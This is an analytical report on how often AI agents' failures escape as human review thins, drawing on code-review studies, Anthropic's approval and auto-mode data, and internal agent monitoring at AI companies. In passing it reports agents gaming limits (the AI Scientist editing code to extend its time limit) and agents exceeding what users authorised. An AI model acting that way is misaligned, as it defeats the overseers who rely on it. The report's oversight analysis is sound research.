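# How often AI agents fail when humans review less of their work: the evidence and the gaps

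## The question and the quantity it asks for

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. It can run commands, edit files, query databases and send messages. Most current agents consist of a large language model plus software that passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. An agent with access to a mail server can send a bad email itself, whereas a chatbot only drafts one for its user to send. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* attributes the new risk to this direct action, since a failure can lose money, create a safety hazard or break a process that other people depend on.

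Organisations that deploy agents therefore use human review, in which a person checks an agent's plan, action or output and can stop or correct it. Review takes staff time, and the volume of work to check is growing. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that proposed code changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. The company responded by letting automated checks approve some low-risk changes without a human reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats human approval of every action as impossible once agents chain many actions together, and recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability.

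A leader who relaxes review requirements saves reviewers hours of work but lets some faults take effect that a reviewer would have stopped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many extra failures get through for each review removed.

### Where a person can check an agent's work

"Human in the loop" covers several different jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, lists jobs including approving a plan, confirming a transaction, monitoring a run and inspecting the finished product. The person sees different information in each job and so can catch different errors.

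A plan is short and quick to check. A reviewer who reads it can notice that the agent has misunderstood the goal, but she can't catch mistakes in details that don't exist yet. For example, "remove the unused accounts" may be a sound plan even if the command that later carries it out matches the wrong accounts.

Approval of single actions comes later, when the agent pauses before a command and waits for a reviewer to allow or reject it. This gives the reviewer a last chance to stop something irreversible, but one task can involve dozens of commands, so many systems ask only in certain cases. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes escalation triggers, under which the agent runs alone until it encounters sensitive data, reaches an irreversible operation or has low confidence in its own result.

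Review of the finished output fits most easily into existing office routines. In software, people usually review a pull request, which is a proposed change to a body of code, before merging it. But a correct output can hide errors made along the way. An agent might email a customer list to the wrong address and still produce a correct report. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that output review can't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people have to judge some of the work while it is running. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, makes the milder claim that even when the tests pass and the reviewer has a compact change to read, the record may not show whether she saw the riskiest decisions.

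Finally, a person can check a sample of completed tasks after the results have taken effect. This is too late to stop any fault in the sample, but someone may fix the cause before the next batch. Such a sample is mainly useful for measurement, and it works best as a blind audit, in which an independent checker doesn't know how much review each item had. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) treats the blind audit as the main tool for comparing two ways of working, because it counts faults the same way for both.

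The position of the review seems to matter a good deal in practice. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run a single action. These rates are weak evidence about faults, because people turn down plans for reasons of taste and most single commands are probably harmless. Still, dropping plan approval is very different from dropping command approval, even if organisations describe both as "less review".

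### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

In an example with invented figures, an organisation's agents complete 10,000 tasks a month, and 4% of the completed tasks are faulty. People review completed tasks before they take effect, and they stop 60% of the faulty ones they review. Measured catch rates vary widely, and some are far lower than 60%.

The *base failure rate*, q, is the share of outputs that are faulty before anyone reviews them. Here it is 4%, or 400 tasks a month. It depends on the agent and its tasks. A test of an agent working alone measures something close to this rate.

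*Escaped failures* are faulty outputs or actions that take effect because no one stopped them. If people review all 10,000 tasks, they stop 240 of the 400 faulty ones and 160 escape. The *average failure rate* is the number of escaped failures divided by the total number of tasks, here 1.6%, which is roughly the rate customers experience.

The *marginal failure rate* is the number of extra escaped failures for each unit of human review removed, from a stated starting level. A leader deciding whether to cut review needs this rate, and none of the other three quantities can replace it. When the base failure rate is 4%, reviewers might catch nearly all of the failures or none of them. If they catch none, the marginal failure rate is zero and the money spent on review is wasted.

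Counts and rates can also move in opposite directions. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), applications to a review agency triple while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. The same would happen at the invented organisation if its agents improved to a 2% base failure rate and it gave them 30,000 tasks. Under full review, the average failure rate would fall from 1.6% to 0.8%, but escaped failures would rise from 160 to 240.

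The gap between average and marginal failure rates is harder to see, and Meta's experience illustrates it. Its system scores each proposed change for risk and passes the safest ones through automated checks. Adams and colleagues report that engineers reverted these changes (undid them after merging) at a third of the rate of other changes, and that these changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Those are average failure rates for two groups, one of which Meta had selected for being safe. At some point Meta raised the cutoff from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. The marginal failure rate of that decision depends only on the changes between the two cutoffs. It is the share of them that caused trouble minus the share that would have caused trouble with a human reviewer. The published rates instead pool all 535,000 changes that the system reviewed. Adams and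 colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to the system at random, and that their throughput measures don't quantify the marginal value of the reviews that automation replaced.

### The formula, and the example worked through

Suppose that reviewers pick which tasks to look at by lottery. Call the number of tasks N, the coverage (the share of tasks that a person reviews) a, and the catch rate (the share of faulty items put before a reviewer that the reviewer stops) c. There are N × q faulty tasks. Under a lottery a share a of them lands in front of a reviewer, who stops a share c of those. The rest get through:

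escaped failures = N × q × (1 − a × c)

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the same calculation in terms of success in *READY or Not*. In their equation, the combined reliability of the agent and its reviewers is the share of cases accepted without review times the success rate among those cases, plus the share sent to review times the success rate among those. If cases are chosen for review at random and every fault that a reviewer stops ends in a correct result, one minus this reliability is q × (1 − a × c).

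Full review (a = 1) lets 160 failures through. If the organisation instead reviews a random 20% of tasks, about 80 of the 400 faulty tasks reach a reviewer, who stops 48, and 352 escape. Removing 8,000 reviews therefore adds 192 failures, or 0.024 per review removed. That figure is q × c, the chance that a task is faulty times the chance that the reviewer would stop a faulty task. Under random selection, it is the same for every review removed.

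Random sampling also has a hard ceiling. Even a perfect reviewer who sees a random fifth of the tasks leaves 320 faults untouched.

A marginal failure rate also has to be stated with its unit. The 0.024 is per finished task reviewed. If people instead approved actions one at a time with the same catch rate, and each task took 50 actions, with one bad action in each faulty task, then removing one approval would add about 0.0005 failures. The number is smaller because the same faults are spread over 50 times as many decisions.

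### Which reviews to cut

Instead of choosing tasks for review at random, the organisation could rank them by risk and review only the riskiest 20%. Suppose these tasks contain 70% of the faults. Reviewers would then see 280 faulty tasks and stop 168. The 112 they miss and the 120 in the unreviewed part would escape, for a total of 232.

| Policy (invented figures) | Reviews a month | Faults stopped | Escaped failures | Average failure rate | Extra failures per review withdrawn |
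|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10,000 | 240 | 160 | 1.60% | – |
| Review a random 20% | 2,000 | 48 | 352 | 3.52% | 0.024 |
| Review the riskiest 20% | 2,000 | 168 | 232 | 2.32% | 0.009 |
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | 400 | 4.00% | 0.024 |

The agent, the reviewers and the hours saved are the same in the second and third rows, but the marginal failure rate differs by a factor of more than two and a half. An agent's marginal failure rate therefore depends on which reviews are cut.

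In general, replace a in the formula with the share of all faults that the reviewed items contain. Under a lottery the two are equal. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, start from this baseline: holding back a random X% of code changes catches X% of the severe faults on average. Their baseline statistical model for Meta did better. The riskiest 5% of changes by its score held 18.7% of severe faults, the riskiest 10% held 27.9%, and the riskiest 50% held 84.6%. Put those shares into the invented organisation (400 faults, a catch rate of 60%) and the value of a review falls steeply from one band to the next:

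| Band of tasks, by predicted risk | Share of faults in the band | Extra failures per review withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 0.090 |
| Next 5% | 9.2% | 0.044 |
| Next 40% | 56.7% | 0.034 |
| Safest 50% | 15.4% | 0.007 |

Dropping review of the safest half adds few failures per review removed. Extrapolating from that to the rest would underestimate the failures added by the last cut about twelvefold, so the definition needs to include a stated starting level of review.

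The assumption that the riskiest 20% contains 70% of faults seems realistic for code. As an example of how Meta tunes the successor to this score, Adams and colleagues describe flagging 10% of changes to catch 60% of those that cause incidents. *DRS-OSS* (2025), an open-source tool of the same kind, captured 86.4% of risky changes in the riskiest 30% of its test set. But a risk score needs a history of which changes broke something. Software teams have long records of this, while an organisation whose agents answer insurance queries may have nothing comparable.

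Reviewers may be able to use the agent's own stated confidence to decide which outputs to check. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with AI tools in regulated firms, has reviewers start with the outputs in which the tool expressed least confidence, which they can't do if the tool states none. Agents with similar accuracy can differ in how well their confidence separates good work from bad. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patient records. Working alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its errors from its successes more sharply. Both review figures assume a 90% success rate for reviewed cases, since no one carried out the reviews.

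Risk-based selection can lose its advantage when there are faults the risk score can't detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment checks in the US food-assistance programme and includes error types that are never flagged, however good the flagging of other errors becomes. When the chance of flagging a detectable error dropped from 80% to 60%, 17 jurisdictions still met the error target by reviewing only flagged cases, compared with 25 that combined flags with ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases.

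The other is that risky items may be harder to judge. Chatrath and colleagues warn that a more selective rule may send reviewers systematically harder cases. Suppose reviewers in the invented organisation stop only half of the faults in the riskiest fifth of items. To keep the overall catch rate at 60%, they must stop five in six of the faults in the other items. Ending review of those other items then releases 100 failures rather than 72, so each review withdrawn adds 0.0125 failures rather than 0.009. That is still well below the lottery's 0.024, but a leader who applied the overall catch rate to every band would underestimate the added failures by more than a quarter.

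### What has to hold for the formula to work

The formula's least realistic feature is probably its constant catch rate. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that review quality can fall when approval requests come too often or under time pressure, and in Anthropic's test of human reviewers the catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends a maximum load per reviewer, beyond which the organisation slows the agents, pauses some of them or adds staff. If reviewers catch a larger share of faults when they review less, the formula overstates how many extra failures a cut causes. Under random selection, however, after a cut from full review to 20% coverage, the catch rate would have to rise fivefold to stop as many faults as before, which is possible from 15% but not from 60%.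 Suppose tired reviewers who check everything stop 15% of faults, while fresh reviewers who check a random fifth stop 85% of the faults in that fifth. Then 340 failures escape under full review and 332 under partial review, so the marginal failure rate is slightly negative.

The catch rate may also fall when the base failure rate falls. In Lijo's model of checking, a reviewer who knows how often the agent errs decides how long to check each item by weighing the time against the harm of a missed fault. With his illustrative values, this reviewer catches about 79% of faults when 4% of items are faulty and about 58% when 2% are. In both cases, about 0.85% of items end up as escaped failures, so the more reliable agent saves checking time without reducing escaped failures. The model assumes an ideally calibrated reviewer, and real reviewers may behave differently. Research on human inspection,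 cited in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives a separate reason to expect a lower catch rate, because people miss rare targets disproportionately often.

Treating faults as independent is another simplification. Agents repeat their mistakes, and one misread instruction can spoil forty tasks in the same way. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of escapes as long as reviewers treat each item in isolation, but it makes any one month's count much less predictable. For this reason, Chatrath and colleagues insist that the statistics must treat the cluster as the unit when cases share a patient, customer or site. Clustering can also make light review more effective than the formula implies. If the 400 faults come from ten causes with forty faults each, a random 20% review with a 60% catch rate has more than a 99% chance of stopping at least one fault from a given cause. Repairing that cause would prevent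 its later faults, so the benefit depends on whether the reviewer finds the first one early and whether anyone follows it up.

The formula also gives every fault the same weight, however much harm it does. Anthropic grades the harm done in agent sessions from 0 to 10. A reversible act confined to a local workspace scores 0, something like deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible harm to the whole company scores 10. Partnership on AI similarly ties the need for checks to an action's stakes and reversibility, with scheduling a meeting at the low end and a financial transfer at the high end. A policy under which 232 failures escape may be worse than one under which 352 do, if the 232 include the wrongly sent payments. An organisation can handle this by running the calculation separately for each class of severity, though it will have little data on the rare, serious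 class. How much money each class of failure costs is a separate question.

Last, the formula treats the agent's work as fixed and covers only what happens to it afterwards. This suits review of finished outputs, but not review during a run, where a correction at step three changes every step that follows. Chatrath and colleagues make the same distinction. When review comes after the agent has finished, an evaluator can replay one set of saved runs under many review rules. When people intervene midway, each rule produces different runs, so each has to be tried out or simulated separately. People also adapt to changes in review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that oversight includes work before the agent starts, such as writing instructions, restricting what the agent may touch and drafting plans with it. A team that loses its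 reviewers may put more care into that work and so lower the base failure rate. But its instructions may get worse if it relied on the reviewers to report what went wrong.

### Fewer reviews or shorter ones

So far "less review" has meant lower coverage. An organisation can also review everything but spend less time on each item, which leaves a at 100% and lowers c. Thin oversight means human review that covers few of an agent's actions or covers them too briefly to find most failures.

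The effect of shorter reviews depends on how quickly reviewers find faults. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that early checks catch the obvious errors and that deeper checks take steadily more effort, because they involve recomputing a result, consulting outside sources or asking an expert. In Lijo's model, too, each extra minute of review adds less than the one before. If reviewers take κ minutes on average to find an existing fault, the chance that they have found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), and the share of all items that get through review as failures is q × e^(−V/κ).

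If κ is five minutes, Lijo's illustrative value, reviewers need about 4.6 minutes per task to catch 60% of failures. Full review of the invented organisation's 10,000 tasks then takes about 764 hours a month. If the organisation cuts that to 153 hours and reviews a random fifth of the tasks at the old pace, 352 failures get through, as before. If it spreads the 153 hours over all the tasks, at 55 seconds each, 333 get through. Shorter reviews of every task catch slightly more failures because the first minute of checking finds more than the fourth.

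The advantage can disappear when tasks take time to understand. Suppose a reviewer needs half a minute to open and understand each task before checking it, and the organisation again keeps a fifth of its review time. Spreading that time across every task leaves about half a minute of checking for each, and 361 failures escape, more than when reviewers check a random fifth of the tasks. For agent work that takes ten minutes to follow, brief review of everything would find almost nothing. Coverage would still be 100%, so an organisation that records only whether a review took place can't distinguish this cut in review time from no cut.

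## How much human review agents get

The amount of review an agent's work gets has four dimensions: coverage, time per item, the reviewer's competence (whether she understands the work well enough to recognise a fault) and her power to intervene when she finds one. In the formula, coverage is a, and the other three together set the catch rate c.

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, arrive at a similar list after fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. They hold that oversight works only if people know what the system can do, can see what it is doing, can control it and can step in before a small error grows. One of their examples is the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments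 faster. A reviewer who read only the finished result would have no reason to reject it.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that approval without comprehension is meaningless. That seems too strong, since a reviewer who can't follow a change may still notice that it touches the payments system when it shouldn't. They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of AI research work and have the people responsible explain them without AI help. If those people can't, development would stop. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also find that leading open-source AI projects now produce more code with fewer human review comments per line. This is weak evidence about understanding, since agents may just write longer code.

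The power to intervene depends partly on speed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. At Anthropic, people almost always review flagged transcripts within a week of the agent's work, which is usually too late to stop a failure but soon enough to learn from it.

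Approval logs don't show how closely anyone looked, so researchers have also asked reviewers directly. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Developers reported that AI-assisted authoring brings more and larger pull requests, and that the load can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review. But reviewers may have moved some of their attention from details to broader questions. Among 322 developers who compared their reviewing with the time before AI-assisted authoring, 71% said it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem. These are self-reports from the 9% of invited developers who responded. The median respondent spends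 6 to 10 hours a week on review, but we can't calculate the time per item without a count of items.

### Approvals inside a coding agent

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve each action, though they could switch the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

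More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work from a user's message until the agent next stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the data also fit less reassuring explanations. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, so she has little need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Not every interruption means the user caught a fault, either. In a sample of 500,000, users were supplying missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced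 users don't interrupt roughly 91% of turns, and no one knows how many of them were watching during those turns. Many could have been, since the median turn lasts only about 45 seconds. They seem less likely to watch the longest turns throughout. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

Fewer interventions can also be a sign of a better agent. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by an AI model, doubled.

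Anthropic can see only individual tool calls (single requests to run a command or use another tool) from agents that other companies build on its models. It classified nearly a million of these calls and found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. People therefore seem less involved where the work is harder to check, although complexity isn't the same as risk, and only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because the model it used for classification sometimes labeled calls as involving a person when none was involved. Involvement can also include giving instructions, not just reviewing work. But the estimates miss any checks that a customer's staff make later, outside Anthropic's view.

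Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of permission prompts and rejected 39% of plans. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users click without reading, because if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. But Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers did show that people approve dangerous commands.

The approval rate also excludes the many commands that never trigger a permission prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses these prompts. About 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% who allow interpreters such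 as Python, which it regards as practically equivalent because an interpreter can run arbitrary code. The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. An organisation could therefore require approval for every command and log many approvals, while people review only a fraction of the commands.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains such bypassing as a way to avoid approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with too many prompts. Anthropic responded by automating the approvals. In auto mode, a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) checks the agent's tool calls and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns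 to manual approval.

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, except for users who had already chosen a different setting. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, and that it would email enterprise customers' administrators before changing the default for those customers.

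The new default removes nearly all human review of single actions for users who used to read every prompt, but it adds an automated check for those who used to bypass the prompts. Auto mode also sets aside the standing rules that allow arbitrary code. The effect on escaped failures therefore depends on how many users were in each group and how carefully the first group read the prompts, so the bypass figures matter as much as the approval rate. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

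An organisation that automates approval of an agent's steps can still have people review the finished product. Adobe and Nuro, two of the companies that Anthropic names as users of auto mode, have agents work through a task and then give engineers a pull request to review.

### Pull requests on public GitHub

GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, keeps a public record of the comments and reviews on each pull request in an open project. Researchers have used these records to estimate how often people review agents' code, and their figures range from rarely to almost always.

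Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review from either a human or an AI. Another 22.7% had reviews only from AI agents, so 84% had no recorded human participation.

In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) split the same underlying collection of pull requests by who opened them. When a person had opened the pull request and worked on it with an agent, 79.0% of the merged ones had no comment or review from anyone except the creator and AI bots. When a bot account had opened it, only 1.3% lacked a human response. Much of this gap probably comes from the rule that the creator's own comments don't count. A developer who asks an agent for a change and submits it from her own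 account isn't counted as a reviewer, even if she read the code. If the agent submits the same change from its own account, her comments on it count as outside review.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' work got more or less independent review than people's depended on whether the researchers counted that developer as a reviewer or as the author.

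| Study | Pull requests counted | What counts as review | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Agent-written, popular projects, merged or not | Any recorded review, human or AI | 61.4% |
| Duma and colleagues | The same | Recorded human participation | 84% |
| Duma and colleagues | Human-written, in projects that also have agent-written ones | Any recorded review, human or AI | 34.5% |
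| Duma and colleagues | The same | Recorded human participation | 69.2% |
| Gao and colleagues | Merged, opened by a person working with an agent | Human comment or review, creator excluded | 79.0% |
| Gao and colleagues | Opened by a bot account, merged or not | The same | 1.3% |
| Gao and colleagues | Merged, human-written | The same | 19.8% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, agent-written | Human review | Over 50% in mid-2025, nearing 14% by early 2026 |

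Even for code that people wrote, the share without human review ranges from about 14%, the baseline Agarwal and colleagues report, to 69.2%. Differences in how studies count review probably explain much of that range, since agents didn't write this code. Adding up Gao and colleagues' counts for all 32,361 closed agent-assisted pull requests gives 56% with no outside human response. Duma and colleagues found no human participation in 84% of a largely overlapping set. Gao and colleagues' figure is lower even though they exclude responses from the creator, most likely because they count ordinary comments as well as reviews.

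Some of these figures count unmerged pull requests in the denominator. An unreviewed change that never enters the code can't become an escaped failure, so a leader who wants to know what gets through should look only at merged changes.

The mix of projects also has a large effect. Duma and colleagues had human-written pull requests to compare for only some of the projects. In those projects, 28.9% of the 9,616 agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 34.5% of the human-written ones, so agents' work got slightly more review. The shares with human participation were nearly identical, at 30.1% for agents and 30.8% for people. In the other projects, 74.4% of the 23,980 agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, a figure calculated by subtraction. Including those projects raises the agents' share to 61.4%, which would suggest that their work gets much less review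 than people's if compared directly with the 34.5%.

Two figures can also differ because they are averaged differently. Suppose one project merges 900 agent-written changes without review, while ten others merge ten each and review them all. The pooled rate is then 90% unreviewed, but the median project reviewed everything. Agarwal and colleagues plot both the pooled rate and the median. The median is closer to what a typical team does, but someone who uses all this software faces something closer to the pooled rate.

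A maintainer may read a change carefully and merge it without commenting, and no choice of denominator can account for reviews that leave no record. Duma and colleagues acknowledge this, but they have to classify pull requests without comments as unreviewed because the record does not show whether anyone read them. Counting comments can also overstate review. Of the human comments on agent-written pull requests, 28% gave instructions to an AI agent and 7% dealt with other automation. The remaining 65% include detailed criticism but also remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). The researchers tried to separate substantive evaluation from such remarks but gave up, partly because their annotators disagreed so often.

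The time from opening a pull request to merging it is a rough upper limit on how long its review could have taken. Gao and colleagues report that, among people with no earlier code in the project, agent-assisted pull requests took an average of 0.18 days to merge (a little over four hours), compared with 3.68 days for human-written ones. About 87% of these agent-assisted pull requests had no outside human response. The researchers suspect that these contributors were picking easy tasks, in which case light review may have been sensible.

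Agarwal and colleagues found that review became more common between mid-2025 and early 2026, but they cite work by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be right, because a project can send more agent-written changes to reviewers while each reviewer looks less closely and catches a smaller share of the problems. Trends at private companies may also differ from those in open-source projects. Newman and colleagues mention a mid-sized company where AI review largely replaced human review after managers demanded twice the output.

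### Inside the companies that build the agents

OpenAI and Anthropic run large numbers of agents on their own research and engineering. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of this internal agent activity. They based the estimate on documents that the two companies published voluntarily, which use different units and cover different periods.

OpenAI published *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment* in March 2026. According to IT Brief UK, the company's automated system monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's steps through a task) over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which OpenAI escalated to staff. The escalated share is 0.01% if there were 10 million trajectories, or 0.001% if there were 100 million. Many of the alerts came from staff trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the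 share for ordinary work is lower.

Anthropic doesn't publish its total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate it from the number its monitors flag. They flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, which the company says is one to two in every thousand, so the total must be between 50 million and 100 million a week. People read about 50 a week, or between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of the total. The calculation combines numbers from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a separate publication on the pace of its AI development, and it covers only the company's most-used internal platform. The headline figure of "less than 0.01%" therefore comes from the top of OpenAI's range, and Anthropic's share is at least a hundred times smaller.

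These percentages cover only what Pistillo and colleagues elsewhere call "dedicated human safety review", in which staff look for dangerous or unauthorised behaviour. They exclude engineers who direct an agent, read its code or reject its result in the course of their own work. Such contact is probably common. The same report quotes an Anthropic finding that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Waiting for input isn't review, but the finding is hard to reconcile with people being absent from 99.99% of the activity.

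The cases that people read aren't a random sample either. At Anthropic, monitors flag transcripts, further automated steps filter and summarise them, and people read roughly one in 2,000 of those flagged. This filtering makes sense for finding trouble. If one transcript in 10,000 contained serious misbehaviour, reading 50 random transcripts a week would turn up a case about once every four years. With good filtering, the 50 could contain a far larger share of the serious faults than of the transcripts, and the formula should use the share of faults.

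But outsiders can't tell how good the filtering is. Safety reviewers never see the faults that the monitors miss, so no one can work out the total from the faults the reviewers find. Anthropic reports that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

Coverage could also fall sharply during an incident, because the number of reviewers doesn't grow with the number of flags. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that adds 5,000 flags. At 50 transcripts a week, reviewers would need almost two years to check them all. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, but the agents could keep acting until someone reached the right transcript.

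## How often a human reviewer catches a failure

The value of a review depends heavily on the catch rate. If reviewers catch 60% of faults, full review in the invented organisation stops 240 faults a month, or one for every 42 reviews. If they catch 13.6%, the rate Anthropic measured among 1,053 people approving an agent's actions, the same reviews stop only 54, or one for every 184. Ending review altogether would then add 54 failures a month rather than 240.

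A low catch rate isn't necessarily a reason to cut review. Raising the rate from 13.6% to 60% would stop 186 more faults a month with the same number of reviews. Whether the organisation can do that depends on why reviewers miss faults.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

For its August 2026 experiment, Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

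Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The auto-mode classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Sampling error on the human figure is about two percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the gap.

The testers also added very little to the classifier. Of the 116 commands it let through, testers refused only six, or about 5%. That is well below their overall refusal rate, so people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Using both checks would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

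Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The late group may have included more careless testers, in which case the drop overstates the effect of a long session on any one person. Testers who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

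Fatigue can't be the main problem, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If people read only a random fifth of the prompts and always worked at that early-session rate, they would stop 17% of a fifth, or 3.4% of all dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% when they read everything. Asking less often would catch more dangerous commands only if people became far more careful than the freshest testers were, or if the prompts they still read contained most of the dangerous commands.

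The 13.6% could be too high or too low for ordinary work. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing at stake. Someone who notices that a command would wipe a disk may still approve it if the disk belongs to a throwaway test environment, and the experiment counts that as a miss, just as if nobody had read the prompt. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably refuse more often. But developers might also miss more, because dangerous commands in real work can look routine, and the planted ones were clearly dangerous.

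In the laboratory experiments on visual search in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but when reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. Giving reviewers something to lose might therefore raise the catch rate without bringing it close to 89%.

Anthropic also sells the automated reviewer that did better in the comparison, and it published the result in the announcement that made that reviewer the default. The announcement doesn't include the list of commands or how often testers refused harmless ones. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agreed on his blog that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that the automated reviewer still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks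 hidden in the content an agent reads.

The classifier's score depends on the kind of danger too. Anthropic's earlier engineering article reports a test of auto mode on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what a member of staff wanted. Auto mode missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. An instruction to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite a project's history. A user who reads the permission prompt has an advantage here, because she knows what she meant. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

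### Rare faults and wandering attention

Most permission prompts are harmless, so a reviewer, like an airport baggage screener, is looking for something that is rarely there. Psychologists have studied this kind of search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first such experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

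According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in at most 10% of displays. Training doesn't remove the effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and US airport screeners.

Earlier explanations focused on how people search and decide. When targets are rare, searchers are more inclined to say that none is present. Eye-tracking studies also show that people often never look directly at a rare target, and are more likely to dismiss it when they do.

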